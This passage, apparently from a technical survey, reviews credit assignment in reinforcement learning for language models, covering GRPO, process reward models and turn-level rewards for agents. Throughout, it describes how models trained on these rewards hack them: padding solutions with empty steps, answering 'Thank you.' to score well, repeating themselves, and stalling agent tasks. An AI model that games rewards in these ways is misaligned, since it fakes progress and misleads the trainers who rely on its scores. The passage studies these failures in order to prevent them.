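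TRACE supports the idea that measuring rewards partway through an output can expose a flaw in the reward. However, it flags whole outputs rather than individual words, and it looks for outputs that earn reward too early. Mentioning a goblin in an otherwise honest answer doesn't help the model reach that answer sooner, so TRACE would probably miss it.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) does pick out individual tokens. It adds to the prompt a description of what each reward checks, then measures how much this changes the model's prediction of each token. But trainers have to write that description, so the method can't find a preference they don't know about.

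Audits of whole outputs have already found unintended preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from only 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Fine-tuning on examples built from these biases made three reward models more robust to superficial cues while largely preserving their general ability.

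*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for flaws during training. It gives a language model groups of higher- and lower-scored responses and asks for flaws found only in the higher-scored ones. The instructions tell the model to leave out neutral style, so it might not report a harmless-looking mention of a goblin. Token credit could help, but only by suggesting candidates, because useful words also earn high credit. Someone still has to decide which words deserve it and then change the reward.

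### Recovering step rewards from totals

The argument that whole-output rewards suffice has theoretical support. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from a reward for each step with learning only from the total. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of outputs from one policy, $\pi_0$, and can't collect more. Their method has three steps:

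1. Using half of the data, fit a model of step rewards that add up as closely as possible to the observed totals.
2. Use this model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
3. Run any learning algorithm that needs step rewards.

The danger is that errors can cancel. If the model overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, it gets the total right for every output that contains both. It would then misjudge a new policy that takes only one of them. The theorem limits this danger with a coverage assumption, which requires the data to include everything the new policy $\pi$ does reasonably often:

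$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_h(s, a \mid \pi)}{P_h(s, a \mid \pi_0)}.$$

Here $P_h(s, a \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the new policy's estimated average reward is then at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of outputs and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct.

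In the proof, different routes can lead to the same state, and what happens after that state doesn't depend on the route taken. Errors that varied between routes would therefore show up as errors in the totals. If the totals fit well, the fitted rewards must also be nearly right for the parts before and after each commonly visited state.

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and the state records only how many choices the agent has made. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step, that action is twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so $C = 2$. The whole sequence of 20 first actions is $2^{20}$ times as common, or about a million, and a cruder analysis would depend on this larger number.

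For language models, however, the state is usually all the text so far, so outputs that diverge never return to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then amounts to coverage of whole outputs. In the example, $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem still applies, but it no longer guarantees that a practical amount of data will be enough. The guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on $C$, so they have the same problem.

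Even with good coverage, learning from totals may need many more examples. The theorem says it is no harder than learning from step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. To keep the bound on the error fixed, the number of examples $n$ must grow with $H^3$, so an output with ten times as many steps requires a thousand times as many examples. This is an upper limit, and far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large practical benefit from step rewards.

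The theorem also assumes the totals are right. If they include a bonus for goblins, the fitted step rewards will include it too. If the total records only whether the final answer is correct, no amount of data will reveal a false step like the one in the face-mask problem.

Their method assigns finer credit by inferring step rewards from outcomes. The theorem is therefore an argument against paying people to label steps, not against estimating each step's contribution. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. Resampling and better critics are attempts to overcome those limitations.

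They also prove two results about step rewards estimated from rollouts. Maximising the total of any fixed policy's step advantages leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward, but maximising the total of its success rates can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. This is a theoretical reason to reward progress instead of success rates, as Setlur and colleagues do.

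Chen, Jia and colleagues' follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lets the learner collect new data as it improves, as GRPO does. With good coverage, learning from totals again needs only polynomially more data. But the paper also gives two-step tasks for which the data needed grows with the square of the number of reward parameters when the learner sees each step's reward, and exponentially when it sees only the total.

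### Step-level comparisons inside GRPO

GRPO already compares steps to some extent. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several outputs in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO's update is the same as if those tokens had received the average reward of the outputs that share them.

Suppose a model writes four outputs. Three begin with the same step, A, and two of those succeed. The fourth begins with B and fails.

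| Output | First step | Reward | GRPO credit for every token | Equivalent credit for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| 2 | A | 1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| 3 | A | 0 | −1 | +1/3 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The outputs that begin with A have an average reward of 2/3. Subtracting the group average of 1/2 and dividing by the standard deviation, also 1/2, gives A a credit of 1/3 in each output. A's credit totals +1 in both columns. A follows the same prompt in all three outputs, so its gradient is the same each time and only the total matters. After A, the outputs diverge and each keeps its own credit of +1 or −1.

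If the four outputs had all begun differently, each first step would have appeared in only one output. Its average reward would be that output's own reward, so the equivalent credits would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, as in ordinary GRPO, with no step-level comparison. Beginnings also have to match exactly, so "Let x = 2" and "Set x = 2" count as different, and a phrase that appears in two outputs after they have diverged is not compared.

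Sullivan and Koller checked how often outputs in the same group began with the same text while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. At least two outputs did so in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. But a group counts even if two outputs share only their first token. The proportion of text in shared beginnings rose sharply as the reward levelled off, so GRPO made the most step-level comparisons when the model's outputs varied least.

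The proof assumes that trainers use each batch for one update and weight all tokens equally, regardless of output length. Under these assumptions, the two updates are identical, so the theorem is a new description of what GRPO already does. It doesn't give GRPO extra information or make its updates less noisy.

The credit in the example is very noisy. If A and B were equally good and every output had an even chance of success, 14 of the 16 possible patterns of reward would still push A up or down. These pushes cancel on average, but a real training run includes only some of the patterns. VinePPO, by contrast, is designed to resample at every step, including late in an output.

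Sullivan and Koller also argue that GRPO has a flaw. Suppose three outputs share a beginning and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while three others earn 0.5 each. The outputs with the shared beginning average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO discourages that beginning even though it led to the best output. GRPO also applies this penalty three times, once for each output that shares the beginning. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the update for each shared token by the number of outputs that share it.

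However, the original weighting is correct if the aim is to raise the average reward, because the model uses that beginning in half of its outputs and currently does worse after it. Dividing by the count gives rare beginnings more influence, which may help exploration but no longer follows the original objective exactly.

λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five maths tests. The Qwen model's average score rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another, though scores on the smallest test were uncertain by about 9 points. Changing how training uses the same outcome reward can therefore still affect scores.

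### Noise in realistic samples

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) explains why GRPO does so well without finer credit. It proves that whole-output rewards give the right update on average, even when individual tokens have unknown rewards of their own. Being right on average doesn't make the updates less noisy, however.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that opposing updates cancel on tokens common to good and bad outputs, leaving stronger reinforcement for tokens more specific to good ones. In its experiments, learning from both kinds of output, rather than only from successes, shifted updates away from formatting and towards reasoning. Tokens that training made more likely also had higher value than those it made less likely, even in failed outputs. But interventions that encouraged this cancellation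 improved training further, so ordinary GRPO hadn't removed all the harmful noise.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that some credit reaches earlier tokens when training backpropagates gradients through the model's attention. For language models this holds only approximately, because gradients can't pass through the random choice of each token.

Direct comparisons show that the remaining noise matters. VinePPO outperformed PPO by estimating credit for the same reward more precisely. Singh and colleagues' equal-budget results concern the resources needed to reduce noise, not whether noise is harmful.

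A critic could reduce it with less compute. Many developers abandoned critics because they made training unstable, but *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) traces most of this instability in long reasoning tasks to how developers updated the model. Small updates with low variance made training stable again.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found that adding an explicit process reward improved their video-editing agent most on its longest tasks, although they note that Sullivan and Koller's theorem makes such a reward look redundant.

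## Do step scores stay reliable when a model is trained on them?

Process reward models (PRMs) can discourage faulty steps that an outcome reward misses, but only if their scores still track good reasoning after the model has adapted to them. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its R1 reasoning model and announced in January 2025 that it had given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's reasons: general reasoning has no obvious small steps to score, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline.

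The final section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extends the warning to any reward that comes from a model instead of fixed rules, because such a reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek used rules to check answers on reasoning tasks, and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable check.

### Needless steps that score well

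Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already reported a PRM failing in this way in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems. A correct answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its PRM score, up to 1. The model learned to pad its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually with single words and emoji. In one solution, steps reading "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. Because these scores were positive, about 40 such steps added as much reward as a correct answer.

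The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, where the untrained model scored 24.90%.

| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| PRM scores | 11.16% after one epoch |
| Normalised PRM scores | 29.66% after two epochs, 12.36% after five |
| PRM scores with both fixes below | 31.44% |

The first fix subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a bad step loses reward and no step can add any. The second gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Most of the scores then cancel in the total, so extra steps can't build up reward. Together the two fixes stopped the collapse, but the PRM then added less than one point over rewarding correctness alone on this model.

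### Why adding up scores favours safe steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that developers use step scores differently in selection and in training. When a PRM picks the best of several finished solutions, developers often judge each solution by its lowest step score. In reinforcement learning, a step's credit is normally its own score plus all later scores. Their method, PURE, brings the selection rule into training. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an output of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

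$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model writes four steps and makes a mistake in the third. The credits, before subtracting any baseline, are:

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines a plan | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Restates the equation | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
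| Simplifies the result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the most credit to the opening, and even the mistake gets positive credit because a good step follows it. The model can get more credit by planning for longer and never attempting the risky part. In one real output from Cheng and colleagues' training, three planning steps got summed credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The first step of the solution, which the PRM scored at 0.90, got −0.17 because of later errors. A softened version of the minimum rule gave every step in that output a small negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

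In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

With the usual setting of $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the mistake.

The minimum rule assigns blame less precisely than its setting suggests. It penalises the two sound steps as heavily as the mistake, just as an outcome reward penalises every step before a wrong answer. It maximises an output's lowest score, which is one number for the whole output. Its main advantage over summing is therefore a better objective, under which adding another safe step does not raise the reward.

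### Three ways to exploit a PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of exploitation:

- **Thinking without solving.** Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric fractions, a model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never substituted a number. Summed credit encourages this.
- **Writing a single step.** The PRM treated text between blank lines as a step. An early version of PURE compared each step with the average step score of the other outputs, which penalised outputs with more steps. The model stopped leaving blank lines and put whole solutions into one step. In the published example, that solution also gives the wrong length for a triangle's median (√545 instead of 30). Comparing outputs token by token removed this incentive.
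- **Answering with no steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and got a high score. The PRM scores each step from the text so far, so it can't tell that no solution will follow.

The minimum rule prevents the first but makes the third more likely to be rewarded, because an output with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. If each step of an honest attempt has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, a ten-step attempt has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, while a polite remark has almost no chance. Only a check of the final answer, or a judge that reads the whole output, would detect that the solution is missing.

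### A few checked answers

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems. The first was rewarded only for its final answers, the second only by the process reward model (PRM), and the third by the PRM on every problem and also for its final answers on a tenth of them. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% of answers |
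|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the checked answers. By step 80 the average score was about 30, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum rule, runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on one benchmark as answers-only training in about 30% as many steps.

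These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the PRM-only version look better than it was. Its reward hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment and, like DeepSeek, call it inevitable. The checked answers prevented it in their main runs.

The best result, 53.3, also calls for some caution because 4.5 points of its five-point lead over answers-only training come from one benchmark, AMC23. The score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. The gains on Qwen2.5-7B were smaller but more evenly spread.

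Checking answers didn't prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's weight in a run that also rewarded correct answers, long, highly repetitive outputs with correct answers appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. They tried marking such outputs as wrong, but the model began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition measure didn't detect.

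### PRMs trained without labels

Part of the weakness may lie in the labels that PRMs learn from. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a PRM, called uPRM, with no step labels and no correct answers. They take a solution, write a plus sign after each step before a suspected first mistake and a minus sign after the mistake itself, then ask how probable a general language model finds these signs. The score for a first mistake at step $j$ is

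$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+},$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. They score many solutions in one long text, so the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones, and train uPRM to pick the positions that score best.

uPRM is not especially good at finding errors. It averages about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels. Yet it was harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues put it into PURE and compared it with a PRM that had the same base model and the same training solutions, but learned from human labels.

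| Model in training | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly empty answers from about update 30 | Unfinished solutions from about update 100 |

The two completed runs suggest that training on a PRM alone does not inevitably lead to hacking, although longer training might still have produced it. They also scored higher on average than answers-only training, by about 4 points for the smaller maths model and 1.7 for the larger.

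uPRM failed less severely with the third model. Asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3, the model correctly explained that there were two cases and then stopped, and uPRM scored the output at 0.99. This is expected under the minimum rule, because adding steps to a sound opening cannot raise its score.

To find out why uPRM was more robust, the researchers trained another PRM in the ordinary way, using uPRM's judgements as labels. The model trained on this PRM's scores wrote a complete solution as one long step, rather than returning to nearly empty answers. The labels seem to matter more than the training method, but nobody has identified what in the human labels made nearly empty answers score well.

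In their experiments, unlike PURE's, checking a tenth of the answers did not reliably improve accuracy or delay hacking. With the human-labelled PRM, hacking began sooner for the smallest model when the checks were included. The two groups built their PRMs on different base models, which could explain the difference. Checking a small number of answers is a useful precaution, but its effect depends on the PRM, and developers can't assume it will be enough.

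### Step scores as a fallback

*VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores only when every output in a group fails. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group because the rewards are identical. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, every output failed on 45.6% of MATH prompts and on 82.9% of prompts in a harder set. VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO when some outputs succeed and others fail, and does not update the model when all succeed.

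When step scores do apply, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the average of such sums in the group. The published gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's results show where the gain came from:

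| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| GRPO without its two divisions | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Same, only when all outputs fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate, step scores for every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The restriction to failed groups matters most. With it, even the crudest use of the PRM, one number for each whole output, worked and came within about a point of VeriGate. Finer credit accounts for at most that remaining point. Removing GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation, without a PRM, did nearly as well.

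To test whether the restriction stops exploitation or only makes it rarer, the researchers took prompts that the model had always failed and scored its outputs with two PRMs, one used in training and one not.

| Training | Training PRM | Second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first method scored high on one PRM and almost zero on the other, which is good evidence that it had exploited the PRM it was trained on. VeriGate's outputs scored higher on the independent PRM, but they were not correct more often on these prompts.

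*VeriGate* also proves that its credits don't change if the PRM raises all the summed scores in a group by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover a PRM that overrates every step by the same amount, which adds more to the sums of longer outputs. Suppose two outputs fail, one with two steps and one with six, and every step scores 0.5. The longer output's opening step gets a credit of +1.73 and the shorter one's gets −0.58. Training can therefore still reward padding on the hardest prompts, where the PRM is also least accurate. Once some outputs succeed, the correctness reward takes over and that incentive disappears.

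### Judging only the correct answers

A group in which every output succeeds also gives GRPO no training signal, and such groups become common as a model improves. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this signal exhaustion. In the paper's training of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off and then fell.

One method, called a rubric-based process reward model (PRM), uses a language model to grade reasoning against a written rubric: 1 for fully correct, 0.5 for minor problems and 0 for a fatal flaw. Despite the name, it gives one score to a whole solution, so it adds new information to the reward without making credit assignment any finer.

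When the rubric score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. After step 300, the answers grew much longer without getting better. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the rubric score approached its maximum. Multiplying the rubric score by correctness prevented this collapse but raised peak accuracy only from 46.3% to 46.7%.

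PAPO adds two advantages that it calculates separately:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + A_i^{\text{proc}}.$$

The first is GRPO's usual comparison of right and wrong answers. The second compares rubric scores among the correct outputs only and is zero for wrong ones. Suppose half of a group is correct, and half of the correct outputs have minor problems. A correct output with sound reasoning gets 1 + 1 = 2, a correct one with minor problems gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong one gets −1. If every output is correct, sound reasoning still gets +1 and flawed reasoning gets −1. PAPO can therefore discourage a bad habit that doesn't change the answer, if the judge notices it.

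PAPO raised peak accuracy on OlympiadBench to 51.3%, from 46.3% with GRPO, and the share of outputs with zero advantage stayed at about 44%. It also did better in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. A larger judge with a finer rubric raised the OlympiadBench score to 54.7%.

Two checks suggest that the judge supplied useful information. Its grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct answers. When Tan and colleagues replaced the grades with random numbers, the model did worse than with GRPO. A model rewarded for length among correct outputs briefly reached 47.0% but ended at 40.5%.

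However, training can still push correct outputs toward what the judge prefers. PAPO's answers grew to about 4,600 tokens. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's answers contained explicit checks of the result, compared with 22.7% of GRPO's. Some of these checks may be useful, and others may be there because the judge scores them highly. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make it a less reliable record of what the model is doing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* extends this concern to training that scores only the final output.

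### Shaping that preserves the best policy

The most cautious remedy adds step scores in a way that can't change which outputs earn the highest total reward. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two extensions of the reward-shaping theorem to PRMs. The simpler one subtracts the output's average step score from each of its step scores:

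$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}.$$

The adjusted scores always add up to zero. For the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.475, and subtracting it gives 0.425, 0.425, −1.275 and 0.425. Adding a thousand needless steps would still leave the total at zero, so padding does not raise it.

The second method adjusts step rewards according to the final result. It raises the step rewards of correct outputs to at least a common level and keeps the total for wrong outputs just below what a correct one earns, however good their steps look.

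Forbes and colleagues tested both on the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 outputs for 5,750 prompts, with each step marked +1 or −1. For each prompt, they checked whether the outputs with the highest total also had the highest final reward.

| Step rewards | Best by final reward, and still best | Best by final reward, but no longer best | Not best by final reward, but now best |
|---|---|---|---|
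| Unadjusted | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Gao and colleagues' differences | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| Either new method | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

The 44.8% makes the unadjusted scores look worse than they are. When several correct outputs tie for the best final reward, any step score that prefers one of them puts the others in this column, even though a PRM is meant to prefer the soundest correct solution. The last column matters more. With unadjusted scores, 30% of top-scoring outputs (3.2 of every 10.6) did not have the best final reward. Gao and colleagues' differences reduced that share to 21%, although ties increased the number of such outputs.

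This tests incentives in a fixed set of outputs. Forbes and colleagues report no training run, and preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. If training credits every step with the output's total, the adjusted scores cancel out and the PRM has no effect. If, as is usual, it credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, the four steps in the example get 0, −0.425, −0.85 and 0.425, plus the final reward. The mistake then gets the most blame, which could speed up learning. But as with Attention Based Credit, the updates no longer follow the final reward exactly, because a later step also changes the average subtracted from earlier steps.

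Even if training works perfectly, a method with this guarantee can't correct the final reward's mistakes, because it can't override that reward. Under the simpler method, the face-mask solution with "2 days in a day" earns the same total as a valid solution, because both answers are right and each solution's adjusted step scores add up to zero. PAPO lets the judge change the objective, so it can rank a sound solution above a lucky one, but a model can also gain reward from the judge's mistakes.

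## Does finer credit matter more in long tasks?

An agent works in turns, and a single reward may cover all of them. Zhang's survey gives typical sizes for one attempt at a task:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 1 | 200–800 |
| AIME and similar maths competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated household and online shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
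| WebArena, web browsing | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench, software repair | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld, control of a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

One bad tool call among dozens hardly changes the final reward, which is why Cursor used hints on such calls when training Composer 2.5.

Whole-output credit makes one turn's effect harder to detect when more turns affect the reward. The advantages along an attempt add up to the reward minus its expected value at the start. If each turn includes the environment's response, the advantages of different turns are uncorrelated, so the averages of their squares add up to the variance of the reward. For an agent that succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, that variance is 0.25. If four turns matter equally, the typical size of each turn's advantage is $\sqrt{0.25/4} = 0.25$. If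 100 turns matter equally, it is 0.05. Whole-output credit varies by about 0.5 in both cases, so detecting one turn's effect takes about 25 times as many attempts in the longer task.

This calculation holds only if the turns are equally important. If one turn decides the result, its advantage is about 0.5 no matter how many routine turns surround it. Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise, but cautions that noise follows no general rule based on length alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, calls credit assignment the central technical problem in training them.

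Long tasks have their own spurious behaviours. Zhang describes the "echo trap", in which agents trained with one reward per attempt end up repeating the same tool calls, and attributes it to noisy credit. Noise alone would not favour repetition on average, but it could strengthen a loop that began by chance.

### Editing film trailers

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared credit by output, turn and token in video editing. They built tasks from 49 films and their trailers, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 of them, and tested it on 81 tasks from six films that it had not seen in training. There were four types of task:

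- **Content Selection:** choose the shots for part of a trailer.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** decide where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the result.

After training with an outcome reward, the agent averaged 32 to 38 turns on each of the first three types and 65 on Fine Cut.

For turn-level credit, the researchers added a second term to GRPO's advantage:

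$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. The second term compares a turn's average score with the scores at the same turn number in other attempts at the task. One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, leaving only the outcome reward.

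Token-level credit came from self-distillation with no outcome reward. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model that was given either reference answers or a suggested next action at every turn.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
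| Outcome and fixed turn rewards | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading turn rewards | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.277 | 0.162 | 41.1 | 1.5% |
| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.044 | 0.000 | 11.8 | 0.0% |

With fixed turn rewards, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. The judge's rules may explain this, because finding new, relevant information could score +1 while routine file operations scored 0, so another inspection could score higher than saving the answer. The judge also penalised repetition only if the agent ran exactly the same command three turns in a row and got the same output. Process reward models in maths similarly encouraged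 padding.

Fading the turn rewards avoided most of this damage. The fading run shared its training with the fixed run up to update 20. Nearly nine-tenths of the fading run's overall lead over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter types, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone.

Because the turn rewards had disappeared by update 30, they probably helped by steering the model early towards behaviour that the outcome reward then reinforced. After these rewards were gone, the agent still made about 100 tool calls per attempt. It also wrote more reasoning per turn than the agent with fixed rewards (1,035 characters against 761), so longer reasoning alone can't explain why the run with fixed rewards failed. Some of the extra calls may be useful, and others may remain because they reduce the reward only slightly.

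The turn rewards gave the agent the judge's opinions as well as finer credit. No run used the judge's average score as a single reward for the whole attempt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the finer credit.

Self-distillation failed in two ways. When the teacher saw reference answers, it rarely disagreed with the student, and training changed little. About 47% of the disagreement fell on 5% of the turns, so averaging over all tokens may have diluted it. When the teacher saw suggestions for the next action, the disagreement per token was about 15 times as large. Reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and the agent looked at no images in 35% of its attempts. A plausible explanation is that a teacher given the next action needs little reasoning, and the student copied this brevity without having the suggestion. Self-distillation also used one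 attempt per task instead of eight. This experiment did not test combining hints at chosen turns with ordinary reinforcement learning, as Composer 2.5 did.

### Length or something else?

The Fine Cut result is consistent with finer credit mattering more in long tasks, but Fine Cut differs from the other types in more than length. The judge rated 36% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as negative, compared with 9–12% for the other types. A single reward for the whole attempt therefore covered a more even mixture of good and bad turns. Gemini models also supplied the turn scores and the entire final score for Fine Cut, so shared preferences could account for some of the gain. Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing used fixed scoring rules.

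Each method had one training run, on one 9-billion-parameter model, and the test included only 26 Fine Cut tasks. The researchers also saw where the fixed run went wrong before choosing when to fade the turn rewards. The experiment is good evidence that turn rewards can help at first and do harm later. The evidence that their benefit grows with task length is weak, because one type of task accounts for nearly all the difference.

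Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *How Much, Then Where*. They reset the environment to intermediate points in an attempt, sample short continuations and train a small value predictor on the results. Each action's credit is the change in predicted value, and the credits add up to the attempt's ordinary advantage. A second component divides each action's credit among its tokens. Their baseline also weights tokens, but starts from one advantage for the whole attempt.

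Across three training runs, the method improved success by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, whose simulated science tasks are the longest of the three. A larger Qwen model also gained most on ScienceWorld (2.7 points, compared with less than one on each of the others), as did a Llama model (2.9 points, compared with about two). Shuffling the credits among actions lowered success on ScienceWorld by 4.0 points, so it matters which action gets which credit.

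Length alone doesn't explain the gains, which were almost equal on WebShop and ALFWorld even though WebShop allowed only 15 turns and ALFWorld allowed 50. Longer tasks are also often harder, which leaves more room for improvement. The method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the baseline, but only 1.25 times as much training time. With the same GPU time, the baseline was still 1.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 1.8 points behind on WebShop.

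Many questions in standard multi-step benchmarks need only one search and one opened document, according to *TRACE* (2026), a turn-level method for search agents that shares its name with the loophole detector. Such questions provide little evidence about delayed credit.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room, which makes it possible to compare actions without generating extra attempts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this in a method called GiGPO:

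1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point.
2. A program finds every state that occurs more than once, within or across attempts, and groups the actions taken from it.
3. Each action gets the reward that followed it, discounted by the number of steps in between.
4. The method subtracts the group's average and adds the result to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

In the paper's example, an agent on a search page clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "Next page" and fails. The table uses an illustrative discount of 0.95 per step.

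| Action on the search page | Discounted reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without discounting, both clicks would have a reward of 1 and get the same credit. The preference for the right product therefore comes from the discount, which rewards finishing sooner. GiGPO also takes no new samples from each state, so it has much less evidence about each action than VinePPO, which runs several continuations.

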